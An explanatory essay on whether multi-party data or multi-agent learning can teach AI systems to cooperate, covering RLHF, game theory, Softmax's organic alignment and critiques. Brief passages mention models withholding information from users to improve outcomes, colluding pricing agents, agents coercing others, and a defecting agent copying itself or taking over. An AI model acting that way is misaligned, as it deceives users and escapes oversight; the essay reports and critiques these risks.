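# Training AI systems to cooperate with data from groups and multi-agent interaction

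## Training on one-to-one exchanges, and what changes with more parties

Large language models are programs that write by predicting, piece by piece, what text comes next. Companies turn them into assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude by training them further, mostly on exchanges between one person and one model (dyadic data). Some researchers want to add multi-party data, which records interactions among three or more participants, human or AI. Others favour multi-agent training, in which a model acts alongside at least one other agent with its own or shared goals. Both groups hope for a better learning signal for cooperation. A learning signal is whatever in the data or the reward determines how training changes a model's behaviour. These approaches have become more relevant in practice as assistants join group conversations and software agents from different organisations start to deal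 with one another.

### How an assistant learns from one person at a time

Training begins with pretraining, in which a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across an enormous body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting base model does little except continue text. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it might continue with the same question about Germany and Italy. Lambert (2025) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, to show why those stages are needed. Web text includes forum threads and film scripts, so a base model has already processed a good deal of group conversation before later training narrows the format to two parties.

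This training starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate chosen examples of good answers. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the standard recipe, needed roughly 10,000 examples. Later recipes use about a million. Developers put every example into a chat template, a format that labels each message with its sender's role. The roles are traditionally "system" for the developer's standing instructions, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. The template that Lambert prints also raises an error unless user and assistant turns alternate. Such a format has no separate role for a second person, so a developer who wants to include one has to write several people's names and words into the "user" turns. It also has no way to show the model choosing to stay silent. Nama, Mendi and colleagues (2026) point out in *When2Speak* that this kind of training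 assumes a reply is always warranted.

The next stage is learning from human preferences. Typically, a paid labeler chats with the model, sees two candidate replies and marks the better one. Sometimes the labeler also rates how much better it is, and the developer later reduces that rating to a simple choice between the two. Developers also collect cruder feedback through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in consumer products. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict these judgements, so that it can score any reply.

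Reinforcement learning uses the score to train the model by trial, making actions that lead to more reward more likely. It changes the policy, the rule that maps what an agent has observed to what it does next, which here is the language model itself. The model writes replies to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the model towards the higher-scoring ones. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from where they began. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point but leaves it less room to raise the score. More recent recipes add tasks with answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems. These tasks do not need a human judge, but the model usually still works on them alone.

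Two features of this procedure matter for cooperation. First, each judgement comes from one person looking at one reply. A reward model combines judgements from many labelers, but none of them has assessed how a single reply affected several people at once. Second, in the standard set-up Lambert describes, each episode consists of one prompt and one reply. The reply does not determine the next prompt, so the model gets no training signal from what anyone does in response. Some developers do train on longer conversations, treating them as multi-step episodes.

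### What "multi-party" can mean

A family group chat shows how many things might change with more parties. DoNews' *AI进不了相亲相爱一家人，怎么办？* (2026), a Chinese-language column, describes Wabi, a messaging app in which a family shares one assistant. The assistant can draft a travel plan, and parents and children can then vote on it or move the dates. Suppose two parents, two teenagers and a grandmother are planning a holiday in such a chat.

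The first difference is that the record has more participants. When the grandmother writes "can you check the trains?", she means the father. The assistant has to work out that she is not addressing it, and later it has to remember which of five people wanted the early departure. Current models have difficulty with this. *Beyond Single-User Dialogue* (2025) added a second user's utterances to conversations in which a model must keep track of what a user has asked for, and reports a notable drop in performance from that change alone. *Know Your Role, Take Your Turn* (2026) summarises earlier diagnostic work in which models were less reliable at recognising who is being spoken to than at picking a suitable response, especially when the speaker names nobody.

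A shortage of suitable training data seems to explain at least part of this. *MultiTalk* (2026) trained an open speech model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) on long conversations among several people. Its score on a set of multi-party tests rose from 2.41 to 8.56, while a model with 30 billion parameters, without that training, scored 2.81. The before-and-after comparison is stronger evidence than the comparison with the larger model, which differs in much besides size. A rival system also reached 9.00 without this data, so training on it is not the only way to score well.

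A separate change is to count more people's interests in the reward. Suppose the father holds the account and gives a thumbs-up to a plan for a beach at the bottom of two hundred steps. The grandmother cannot manage the steps, but she has not posted since breakfast. If the reward comes from his rating, her difficulty does not affect it, however many people speak in the transcript. A developer could instead base the reward on how the plan turns out for all five people, without changing the conversation.

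*SDARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how models respond to stigmatising remarks, gives some reason to distinguish between adding participants to a conversation and considering more people's interests. In one-to-one exchanges, models were more likely to reinforce a stigma when the user expressed it than when the user was its target. In group dialogues, models reproduced the stigma significantly more often when the researchers replaced the target and a defender with more people who endorsed it. The researchers concluded that the models were accommodating the user, or what the group seemed to want, at the expense of the person affected. That interpretation is plausible, though the test measured finished models and did not compare ways of training them. The results do suggest that a group conversation can pull a model towards the majority view without leading it to weigh everyone's interests.

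Several agents may also be learning at once. For example, the daughter's calendar agent and a travel company's booking agent might also post in the chat, while each agent's developers keep updating it on its own results. The booking agent may learn that the assistant accepts the first price it is offered. The assistant may then learn to haggle, and the booking agent may learn to start higher. This changes the problem even though no more humans have joined and the reward is the same, because each agent's best behaviour now depends on what the others are still learning.

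Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, argue that developers currently train agents as if everyone else were part of a fixed environment. They cite the example of many AI companies' crawlers, which together knocked small code-hosting sites offline while seeking the same training data.

Research described as "multi-agent" often involves only two agents. Piche and colleagues trained models in three two-player games, and list the restriction to two players among the limitations of their work. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) also put two agents in each game, although each agent met many different partners during training. Two agents are enough to study simultaneous learning, but not many of the difficulties that arise in groups, such as working out who in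 a crowd let the others down, or coping when three members side against a fourth. A result showing that multi-agent training produces cooperation is therefore not, by itself, evidence about interactions with more than two parties. Training can also use multi-party data without any simultaneous learning, as when a model learns from transcripts of six people talking.

### How a model can meet group data

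Whatever the number of parties, a model can learn from them in different ways. One is to read interaction traces, which are recorded sequences of what several participants said or did. Nama and colleagues built a dataset of traces from 16,000 conversations, marking at every turn whether an AI participant should speak or stay quiet. Another language model wrote the conversations, including the lines of their two to six human speakers, so the participants in a trace need not be real people. Once traces exist, learning from them takes few additional resources. But they are fixed, so if the model would have said something different at some turn, the record cannot show how the group would have responded.

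Simulated groups supply those reactions. The model takes part, and software plays everyone else. The other players may be copies of the model (self-play), simple scripted players, or user simulators, which are models trained or prompted to behave like human users. The model's actions now have consequences, and the simulation can be run thousands of times. But the simulation determines those consequences, and a simulated person may be far easier to please than a real one.

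Having a model take part in conversations with real people removes that doubt but raises others. In November 2025, OpenAI began a pilot of group chats in ChatGPT in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan, with up to 20 users in a conversation. OpenAI's launch post, *Group chats in ChatGPT*, says the company had taught the model when to respond and when to stay quiet. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) observed that most users so far preferred to use AI one-to-one, and that access to group conversations could change how technology companies learn about people's social lives, "for better or worse". OpenAI's help page, also titled *Group chats in ChatGPT*, says that users have been unable to start new group chats since July 9, 2026, and that existing ones are becoming read-only. Collecting data from live groups depends on people wanting an assistant in the conversation and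 accepting what the developer may do with the record.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Most experiments on whether learning agents cooperate use some version of a small game from the 1950s. Two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The numbers below are commonly used payoffs, with A's listed first.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
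| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, if B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A does better by defecting either way, and since the game is symmetric, so does B. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. This is the simplest case of a social dilemma, a situation in which each agent gains by acting selfishly (defecting) but all lose if everyone does.

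Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies where no player can gain by changing only their own. It is the only equilibrium in a single round. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player could raise their payoff from 3 to 5 by defecting. Although an equilibrium is stable in this narrow sense, it can still be bad for everybody.

Repetition changes the calculation, because a partner can respond to what happened before. How much that matters depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a player multiplies a payoff for each round of delay. It can stand for patience, or for the chance that there will be another round at all. Suppose the partner cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever, a strategy that game theorists call grim trigger. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*,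 a set of course slides, compare the two options open to a player who faces it:

- Cooperate throughout: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)
- Defect from now on: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperation does at least as well as defection when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ ≥ 0.5. Defecting gains 2 points in the current round and loses 2 points in every later round. The later losses at least equal the gain when the next round counts for at least half as much as this one.

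The threshold rises with the temptation to defect. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is 10 instead of 5, Jackson and colleagues show that δ has to be at least 7/9, or about 0.78. The threshold also depends on how the partner punishes defection. Tit-for-tat copies the other player's previous move, so it returns to cooperation once that player cooperates again. Against tit-for-tat, the original payoffs require a δ of at least 2/3, since a player can defect once, take one round of retaliation and then return to mutual cooperation.

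Meeting the threshold of 0.5 makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. *Repeated Games*, lecture notes from the University of Georgia, explains that two players who always defect are also in equilibrium in the repeated game, at any level of patience, because neither gains by being the only one to cooperate. The argument for cooperation also requires that the players not know which round is last. If they know, both defect in that round, which leaves no future cooperation to protect in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Experimenters nonetheless tend to fix the length, at 10 rounds for Piche and colleagues and 100 for Weis and colleagues. This may matter less than theory suggests, since Piche and colleagues found no difference in practice between training on games of fixed and random length.

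Agents can fail to learn to cooperate even when a cooperative equilibrium exists. Suppose agent A has learned, over many rounds with a cooperating partner, that cooperation earns 3. Meanwhile, B has found by experimenting that defecting against A earns 5. When B switches to defecting, A's cooperation earns 0, so what A learned is out of date. A then learns to defect too, and B's payoff falls from 5 to 1. Each agent learned correctly from its own experience, but together they reached the worst joint outcome in the table.

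This difficulty is called non-stationarity. Each learner's environment keeps changing because its co-players are learning too. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the environment follows fixed rules. That assumption holds well enough when a model answers prompts from a fixed dataset and a frozen reward model scores its answers. It fails when the other party is adapting to the model at the same time, and much of the research on training agents together is aimed at fixing this problem.

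## The view that group interaction is a richer source of training data

One response to the limits of one-to-one training is to keep the usual learning methods and change the data. Supporters argue that a single user's approval leaves out effects on other people, since a user can be pleased with a reply that harms somebody who never saw it. They add that groups show much that one expert's answer hides, because members correct each other, disagree, repair misunderstandings and impose sanctions, which are penalties or signs of disapproval for breaking a norm (a pattern of behaviour that a group's members expect of one another). They also hold that cooperation shows in outcomes over weeks, which no rating of a single reply can measure. If they are right, records of groups working together over time should contain information about cooperation that one-to-one data lack.

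Different people make different parts of this argument, and few defend all of it. In *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025) focus on the other parties in an interaction, arguing that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, has to be "a dynamic and social process". Chen, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Align AI to Dynamic Human-AI Workflows*, want developers to optimise whole sequences of interaction instead of isolated replies.

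The start-up humans& combines the two concerns. It raised $480 million when it was three months old and had a team of about 20, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly launched AI startup Humans& raises $480M round backed by Nvidia, GV* (2026). One of its founders, Georges Harik, has said that people accomplish things mostly in teams. Felicis, a venture capital firm with a stake in the company, gives a more technical reason for betting on it. The firm argues that existing rewards train models to pursue the most immediate "right" outcome, while a group's effectiveness depends on long-term performance.

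### Learning from strangers on Instagram

The idea predates today's chat assistants. In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (2022), Krishna, Lee and colleagues compared the usual way of training AI to locking it alone in a room with a stack of books. They built an agent that posted questions under people's Instagram photos and used the answers to train a computer-vision model. It asked, for example, what the counter in a kitchen photo was made of.

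The agent had to find questions that would teach the vision model something and that strangers would also bother to answer. The researchers therefore combined two rewards:

R = α · R_interaction + (1 − α) · R_knowledge, with α between 0 and 1

R_knowledge was the vision model's uncertainty, so questions about unfamiliar things scored higher. R_interaction was a classifier's estimate of how likely a question was to draw an informative reply. The classifier learned from the agent's earlier posts, where a question that brought in no new information counted as a failure. Instagram users therefore taught the agent by answering or ignoring its questions, without having to rate anything.

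Over eight months and 236,000 questions, the share of the agent's questions that drew an informative answer rose from 22% to 33%, fairly close to the 37% for questions that human editors had reworded to attract replies. The vision model's accuracy on a test set of social-media images rose from 18.13% to 39.44%. Training on the same number of labels from existing datasets raised accuracy only from 11.24% to 17.45%, though the gap is partly because the test images were the same kind that the agent was asking about.

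One comparison agent received only the knowledge reward (α = 0). It asked 274,893 questions but got about 30,000 answers, compared with 70,000 for the full agent, and levelled off at 31.4% accuracy. Many of its questions were too much work to answer, such as whether some tools were designed for a left-handed person. Another agent received only the interaction reward (α = 1). It had the highest response rate, but it settled on easy questions about colours and the time of day, and its data did not improve the vision model. People's reactions were of little use unless combined with a separate measure of whether the questions served their purpose. An assistant rewarded only for how well a group receives its messages could likewise settle on messages that get good reactions but serve little purpose.

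The experiment is weaker evidence about groups than its size suggests. The agent put each question to the person who had posted the photograph, so it learned from a huge community mostly one person at a time. It learned which questions people will answer, and came to ask more about materials and colours and less about why someone was wearing gloves. Krishna and colleagues describe this as learning social norms, which seems fair, but these norms have little to do with how people settle disagreements or divide work.

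### People who are missing from the record

Carichon and colleagues give the example of an earthquake after which AI agents have to arrange medical aid on behalf of a humanitarian organisation, two national governments and a commercial logistics company. The humanitarian organisation wants aid to follow need, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company cares about costs and contracts. Carichon and colleagues argue that the agents could agree on the task, or even reconcile their clients' preferences, and still act against basic human values. If each agent had learned only from its own client's approval, a deal that left out a remote district could still earn good ratings from all four clients.

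The premise about missing effects is therefore sound, but group data would only partly solve the problem. A full transcript of the negotiation includes four parties but nobody from the remote district. Adding participants helps those who take part and anyone they speak up for. To cover everyone else, developers need a reward that counts the effects on them. They could also add such a reward to one-to-one training, for instance by asking labelers to consider third parties. This part of the case supports changing what developers reward more than it supports collecting conversations from different people.

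### What groups show and what they hide

Suppose a programmer proposes a fix, a colleague replies that it will break the billing page, and the programmer thanks her and revises it. An expert's answer to the same problem would contain only the final fix. The exchange also shows what the objection was, who was able to raise it and how the programmer responded.

Chen and colleagues draw on social science to explain why such details matter. Members of effective teams develop transactive memory, a shared understanding of who knows what, so they can send a question to the right person. They also develop shared expectations about roles, which help a medical trauma team, for example, coordinate quickly with little discussion. A transcript in which people consult and defer to one another contains evidence of both.

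The same research describes how groups go wrong. Members tend to discuss information they all share and neglect what only one of them knows. They converge before exploring the options. They forget ideas while waiting for a turn to speak, or keep quiet for fear of being judged. A model that learns to imitate ordinary meetings would pick up these habits along with the good ones. Carichon and colleagues warn that conformity and deference to a dominant agent can lead a group to irrational or unjust decisions, and they expect this to become more common as developers reward agents for collaborating.

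Some of these failures also don't show in the transcript. If the colleague who knows about the billing page stays silent because somebody snapped at her last time, the transcript shows a quick, friendly agreement. Readers can't tell it from a good decision without finding out later whether the billing page broke. The claim that groups display cooperation is therefore much stronger when the record includes results. Testing it would also require directly comparing models trained on group records with models trained on experts' solo work.

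### Judging cooperation by later results

Chen and colleagues give the argument about time a mathematical form. Instead of a reward model's score r(x, y) for a single output y to a prompt x, they propose to maximise a total over the whole interaction. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

E[ Σₜ r(xₜ, hₜ, aₜ; τₜ) ]

Here E is the average over possible interactions, xₜ is the situation at step t, hₜ is what the person does, aₜ is what the AI does, and τₜ is everything that happened before. The same action by the AI can now earn a different reward depending on how the person responds and on their earlier interaction. Chen and colleagues call partners complementary when they earn more together than the better of the two would earn alone.

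For example, a programmer using a coding assistant may prefer code that comes without caveats, and accept it. If that leads her to stop checking the code, faults build up. An assistant that admits uncertainty may please her less at the time but leave her with better code a month later. A developer who trains on immediate preference would teach the assistant to omit useful caveats.

This is a good argument for longer records, but it gives little reason to include more people in them. The formula has one person and one AI, so long one-to-one interactions could supply everything in it. The wider recommendations come from a two-day workshop in September 2025 with 70 participants from 43 institutions, about half of them from the social sciences. They are informed judgement, and nobody has yet tested them by training a model this way.

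The larger difficulty is turning a late result into a learning signal. A program can check a piece of code in seconds, but a successful six-week project yields one result for perhaps thousands of messages, with no indication of which ones helped. Shi, Chen and colleagues make a related point in *Experiential Reinforcement Learning*, that a single score tells a model whether an attempt worked but not why it failed. They consider this a particular problem for collaboration, which is social, drawn out and hard to score. In their method, the model writes a reflection on a poor attempt and uses it to try again, and further training then teaches it to produce the successful second attempts directly. The method beat standard reinforcement learning on reasoning and tool-use tasks, but it requires a second try at the same task, which a team cannot have with a six-week project.

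Chen and colleagues acknowledge that reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, that human interaction data are expensive, and that long-term studies are scarce. They also warn that a model rewarded for later results might learn to withhold information from users, or to make them more sceptical, without their agreement, because doing so improves the eventual outcome. They regard this danger as a reason for more research, which is reasonable, but it is also a reason not to rush to deploy systems trained this way.

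### The group conversations already in pretraining text

A sceptic can accept most of this and still doubt that anyone needs new data. Forum threads in pretraining text already show people correcting one another, moderators banning members and quarrels that last for years. If a base model has already learned from these threads, developers may only need to get it to use what it learned.

*Humanlike Multi-user Agent (HUMA)* (2025) gives this objection some support. It describes a group-chat facilitator built around a language model, with software that handles when to speak, whom to address and what to do when messages overlap. The software also imitates human response times and typing. In a study with 97 people in four-person chats, participants received the facilitator much as they did human managers. Good design can apparently provide some of the abilities that supporters of group data expect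 to get from training, although people may like a facilitator that doesn't help them cooperate any better.

Supporters can reply that later tuning on one-to-one exchanges narrows the model, so it may know a lot about groups but seldom use that knowledge. Finished models do still struggle in group and multi-agent settings. Text.ai, which makes a group-chat app, tested nine leading models on when an AI should speak or stay silent, and the best passed about two thirds of the scenarios (*Text.ai Open-Sources the First Social AI Benchmark to Measure Multiplayer Intelligence*, 2026). On CooperBench, a benchmark of 652 programming tasks, pairs of agents running the 2025 models GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent doing both parts of the work. The benchmark's documentation attributes 42% of the failures to breakdowns in expectations, more than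 to poor communication or broken commitments.

These results show that training on web text has not been enough, but they leave open whether tuning is to blame or the models never learned the skill. Testing the same model on the same group tasks before and after tuning would help separate the two explanations. If tuning suppresses a skill the model already has, a modest set of group examples at that stage might restore it without a large new source of data.

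Another reply is that raw traces often don't show who knows what. In a forum thread, for example, one person advises restarting the server and another says not to. The second person may have written the software or may be guessing, and the two may have settled the matter by private message. In the formal account by Chen and colleagues, each person's actions depend partly on goals, beliefs and expertise that others may not be able to observe. A model that reads the thread has to infer them from the words.

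This weakness of web text applies equally to a new collection of group chats. To overcome it, a developer would have to record what each member knew at the time, perhaps by asking them or by setting up tasks in which researchers hand out the information. *Humans Learn Language from Situated Communicative Interactions. What about Machines?* goes further and proposes that artificial agents acquire language by taking part in communication. An agent that takes part can ask the second person how she knows, but it still needs people to talk to and their permission.

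### Consent when only some members agree

Krishna and colleagues worked with public posts, which made permission simpler. Their agent introduced every question as coming from a computer science research project, and crowd workers checked the questions for offence before posting. Forty-eight hours after each post, the researchers sent the account holder a message explaining how the data would be used and offering a way to withdraw the answer. A university ethics board approved the procedure. But people learned the full purpose only afterwards, and had to act if they objected. The procedure also didn't provide for messaging other people who appeared in the photos, such as a woman whose life vest the agent asked about and whom the user described as wearing a big coat.

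Private groups make this problem much harder. Suppose four members of a family agree to share their chat with a developer and the teenage son refuses. The developer could delete his messages, but his sister's "sorry you failed the exam" would still reveal his result. Deletion also damages the data, since a correction makes little sense without the mistake. Inventing replacement messages would preserve the flow of the conversation but make part of the record simulated. Requiring everyone's agreement respects the son's refusal, but it excludes many groups, probably including a disproportionate number with serious disagreements. Those groups' conversations would show the most about repair.

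Workplaces offer longer records with clearer results. Stanford University (2026) reported on a plan by two researchers, Wang and Goldberg, for a "Large Coordination Model" that would learn from anonymised workplace data, including calendars and emails, to predict the next event in a sequence. The proposal won $100,000 and access to Google DeepMind's resources in a contest. Removing names gives limited protection in a small team, where anyone can recognise the manager as the person who meets everybody once a week. The developer cannot completely scramble identities, because the data must show when the same person attended two meetings for the model to learn coordination. Employees may also find it hard to refuse if their employer wants to take part.

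Asking for consent may change what people say. Krishna and colleagues found no statistical difference in response rates when their agent identified itself as an AI, but people risk very little by answering a question about a kitchen counter. Team members who know that a developer is keeping their arguments may argue less in writing.

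## The view that cooperation has to be learned among other learning agents

Records of group interaction are fixed, but people and agents keep adapting to the model they are dealing with. For example, a booking agent may open with a higher price once an assistant has learned to haggle. Some researchers conclude that no fixed dataset can teach cooperation, and that agents have to learn it among other agents that are also learning.

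### Learners that set each other problems

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) describes a person alone with a Go board, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to place stones all along the edge, and whoever finds it has nothing left to learn. Adding an opponent who places white stones turns the task into Go, which people have studied for thousands of years.

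Researchers at DeepMind used the word autocurriculum for a sequence of challenges that learners create for each other by adapting. When one player changes strategy, the other's best reply changes too, and learning that reply creates a new problem for the first player, so nobody has to design the next exercise. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), for example, simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to barricade themselves behind boxes, the seekers learned to use ramps to get over the walls, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps in place beforehand.

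Cooperation can also generate such a sequence. In a shared fishery, each fisher gains by catching more until the stock collapses. The community can agree to punish overfishing, but punishment is a burden that each member would rather leave to others. If the community hires guards, somebody has to watch them. Leibo and colleagues call this the "no-free-lunch" property of social dilemmas, and hypothesise that it may push societies to develop ever more elaborate institutions. They list as open questions whether anyone can formalise the property and what experiments could refute it.

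Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues set out a wider research programme in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020). They observed that many of AI's famous successes came in games such as chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players have no reason to cooperate. They wanted more work on understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments and building institutions. Commitment can matter in heavy traffic, for example, where one self-driving car may let another in only if the other can commit to continuing across the lanes.

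The following year, Dafoe and a partly different group wrote in a *Nature* comment, quoted in The Living Library's *Cooperative AI*, that the field had long been steeped in "methodological individualism", the habit of studying one agent at a time. But their programme doesn't depend on training agents in populations, since it also includes translation software and reputation systems, which can help people cooperate without such training.

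### Softmax and organic alignment

A much stronger claim comes from Softmax, a company co-founded by Emmett Shear, who also co-founded the streaming site Twitch and was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI. According to its mission statement, *Align to flourish*, organic alignment occurs when individuals who depend on each other adopt their group's flourishing as a shared goal. For example, liver and muscle cells do different jobs but both serve the organism. Softmax sees the same process in animal packs and human societies, and wants to bring it about among AI agents and eventually between agents and people.

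Softmax contrasts this with hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system obeys a person or a set of rules. That works until the person or the rules are wrong, which Softmax thinks becomes more likely as the system gets smarter. Hierarchical alignment would therefore work best on weak systems, even though people need it more for capable ones.

Softmax uses reinforcement learning in simple, game-like worlds with many agents. In Metta AI, its open-source project, agents move around a grid, collect diamonds, turn them into energy and spend the energy to earn rewards. They can share resources, or attack each other and steal them. Some agents are "kin" and share rewards. One hypothesis to explore, according to the project's documentation, is that such bonds help cooperation develop.

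If small groups learn to align, Softmax plans to treat each group as one larger agent and train these larger agents together. It would repeat this until the agents could align with humans. Shear compares the plan to how language models learn from all kinds of text before developers specialise them. In The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures*, he described training agents on every kind of team and strategic situation to make a "surrogate model for cooperation", which developers could then adapt to particular uses.

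Developers usually want training to converge, meaning that the policy stops changing much. Softmax wants to delay convergence. TBPN Digest's *Twitch co-founder Emmett Shear's new AI safety startup Softmax* (2025) summarises Shear's argument that agents which settle too soon learn a task without learning how to interact. For example, two agents might learn to divide every map into east and west. They would do well together, but neither would know what to do with a new teammate who divides maps into north and south.

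The opposite problem can also occur. Softmax's *research that inspires us* points out that when the environment consists of other learners, learning "does not predictably converge". The agents therefore need enough change to keep exploring and enough stability to build on what they have learned. Softmax relies on careful design of the game worlds to provide both, but has not shown how much variety is enough.

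### Supercooperation and the red button

*Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026) makes Softmax's case for training language models this way too. The essay begins with an online poll in which everyone privately presses one of two buttons. If more than half press blue, everyone lives. Otherwise, only those who pressed red live. Red guarantees your own survival, which is a standard game-theoretic argument for pressing it. But red saves everyone only if everyone presses it, while blue needs only a majority.

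When people gave the poll to language models, quick answers often favoured blue, and longer reasoning more often led to red. Agarwal suspects that models pick up cooperative habits from human text, and that training on mathematics and code teaches them to reason their way out of those habits. According to the essay, small changes in wording also change the answers, so the pattern is suggestive at most.

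Agarwal's remedy is "Reinforcement Learning from Social Evolution", in which models would practise bargaining, forming coalitions and repairing trust in environments where these have real consequences. The aim is "supercooperation", in which agents notice when their choices depend on each other and maintain cooperation that selfish agents cannot easily undermine. Agarwal compares this with coding, where models learned a good deal by reading programs and became far more reliable once they could run their code and see whether it worked. However, a programmer can write a test for a sorting function, and Agarwal offers no equivalent test for whether a group has cooperated well. Agarwal also reports no results from models trained this way.

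Softmax's *Writing* lists two further essays from October 2026, by David Bloomin and Shear. *Origins of Trust* starts from the premise that every alignment plan ends with AI systems that people trust, and is about two theories of where that trust comes from. *The Field of AI Alignment* covers what each of the main approaches assumes, who works on it, who funds it and where it is weakest.

Taken together, the case for learning in populations depends on four claims:

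1. Partners adapt, so fixed data cannot teach cooperation.
2. A population of learners generates the lessons that fixed data lack.
3. Selection within the population favours cooperation.
4. Agents that learn to cooperate with each other will also cooperate with people.

### What populations add to fixed data

The claim about fixed data is too strong. Records of past negotiations, for example, show many people adapting to one another. A model could learn from these records a general rule, such as tit-for-tat, for responding to whatever a partner does. Agarwal's comparison with coding also suggests that practice builds on what models learn from data. Developers could collect new records after each release, so that the model and its partners would in effect learn from each other slowly.

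Populations of learners don't always generate useful lessons. In rock-paper-scissors, learners can cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back forever. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that agents in richer games can fall into similar cycles if they forget old strategies. Successful self-play systems therefore usually train against a wide range of their own past versions. Leibo and colleagues suggest that humans escaped such cycles through an exceptionally long cultural memory, which would mean that learning in populations depends partly on stored records.

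The evidence for autocurricula is also strongest where cooperation is absent. The best examples Leibo and colleagues give are systems such as AlphaZero, which became extraordinarily strong at chess and Go by playing against itself. The two players in these games have directly opposed interests, so the success of these systems shows that learners can drive each other to great skill, but not that they can drive each other to cooperate.

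### When selection favours cooperation

Group life does not favour cooperation by itself. Take the prisoner's dilemma from earlier, with 3 points each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. Suppose a fraction p of a large population always cooperates and the rest always defect. Agents meet at random and play a single round. The average payoffs are:

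- Cooperators: 3p
- Defectors: 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p

Defectors earn more than cooperators at every value of p. If policies with higher payoffs become more common, whether by learning or copying, cooperation dies out, even though a population of cooperators would earn three times as much as a population of defectors.

The result changes if similar agents tend to meet. Let r be the probability that an agent meets its own type for certain, and suppose that otherwise it meets a random member of the population. The payoffs become:

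- Cooperators: 3r + 3p(1 − r)
- Defectors: r + (1 + 4p)(1 − r)

A few cooperators can now spread among defectors if r is above 1/3. Once nearly everyone cooperates, r must be above 1/2 to stop a few defectors from spreading. Agents might meet their own type because they interact mainly with relatives or neighbours, or because they can recognise cooperators and choose them as partners.

Repeated contact can have a similar effect, since a partner can then reward cooperation and punish defection. *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) notes that theories of reciprocity explain how unrelated, self-interested individuals can achieve more together, but that the best-known strategies, including tit-for-tat, are inflexible because they don't try to infer what others are thinking. Software agents may also have other options. *Similarity-based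 cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues) explains that agents can cooperate even in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they are transparent to each other. Such transparency would be hard to arrange between agents whose owners keep their workings secret.

Softmax builds some of the helpful conditions into its games. *The alignment league benchmark* describes a game in which agents gather resources on an asteroid and defend their base from a hostile swarm. They can communicate only by moving and displaying symbols such as hearts. The benchmark assigns agents to teams at random to find those whose teams do better than others. This is a sensible way to find good teammates, but each team receives one collective score, so its members have little to gain by betraying each other. A high score would therefore show that agents can coordinate, but not that they resist the temptation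 to defect.

### Cancers and coups

Cells meet these conditions very well, which weakens the comparison with biology. Nearly all the cells in an animal descend from one fertilised egg and share its genes, and most can pass those genes on only through the body's eggs or sperm. Agents that belong to rival companies have no such shared interest. Copies of a single model might resemble cells more closely, but they would share interests with each other, not necessarily with people.

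The fact that organic alignment is common in nature also doesn't show that it is better than control from above. Evolution has no designer who could try such control, so nature offers no fair comparison.

Shear accepts that organic alignment can fail. In an exchange on Twitter, he said its failures look like cancer, while those of hierarchical alignment look like coups. Every agent has to keep aligning itself, and any of them can make a mistake at any step. But he argued that agents that already share a stable pattern of cooperation get better at maintaining it as they get smarter.

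His critic replied that such a pattern is safe only if attackers don't have too large an advantage over defenders. If they do, one defecting agent can do great damage before the others respond, even if most of them want to cooperate. Shear answered that a body needs both cells that try to stay aligned and an immune system for when they fail, and that an AI system trying to take over everything would already be cancerous. The critic still worried that such defences would provide only a false sense of security against a strong enough attacker.

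It seems right to judge Shear's proposal by the balance between attack and defence, as in this objection, because the word "cancer" can make the failures sound small and slow. Tumours usually take years to grow and stay within one body, while a software agent might copy itself across many computers in minutes. An immune system for agents would also need somebody to decide what counts as cancerous. In The Cognitive Revolution interview, Shear imagines an AI police force that catches criminal agents. That would bring back some control from above, along with the old problem of who oversees the police.

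### From fellow agents to people

Even perfect cooperation among agents could be bad for everyone else. Dafoe and colleagues give the example of sellers who cooperate to keep prices high, and cite work suggesting that pricing algorithms may do this without explicit communication. They also warn that agents can use cooperative skills to coerce others. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. They still expect large, widely shared improvements in cooperative ability to do more good than harm, partly because gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everybody has them. That argument is weak if AI agents improve much faster than people do.

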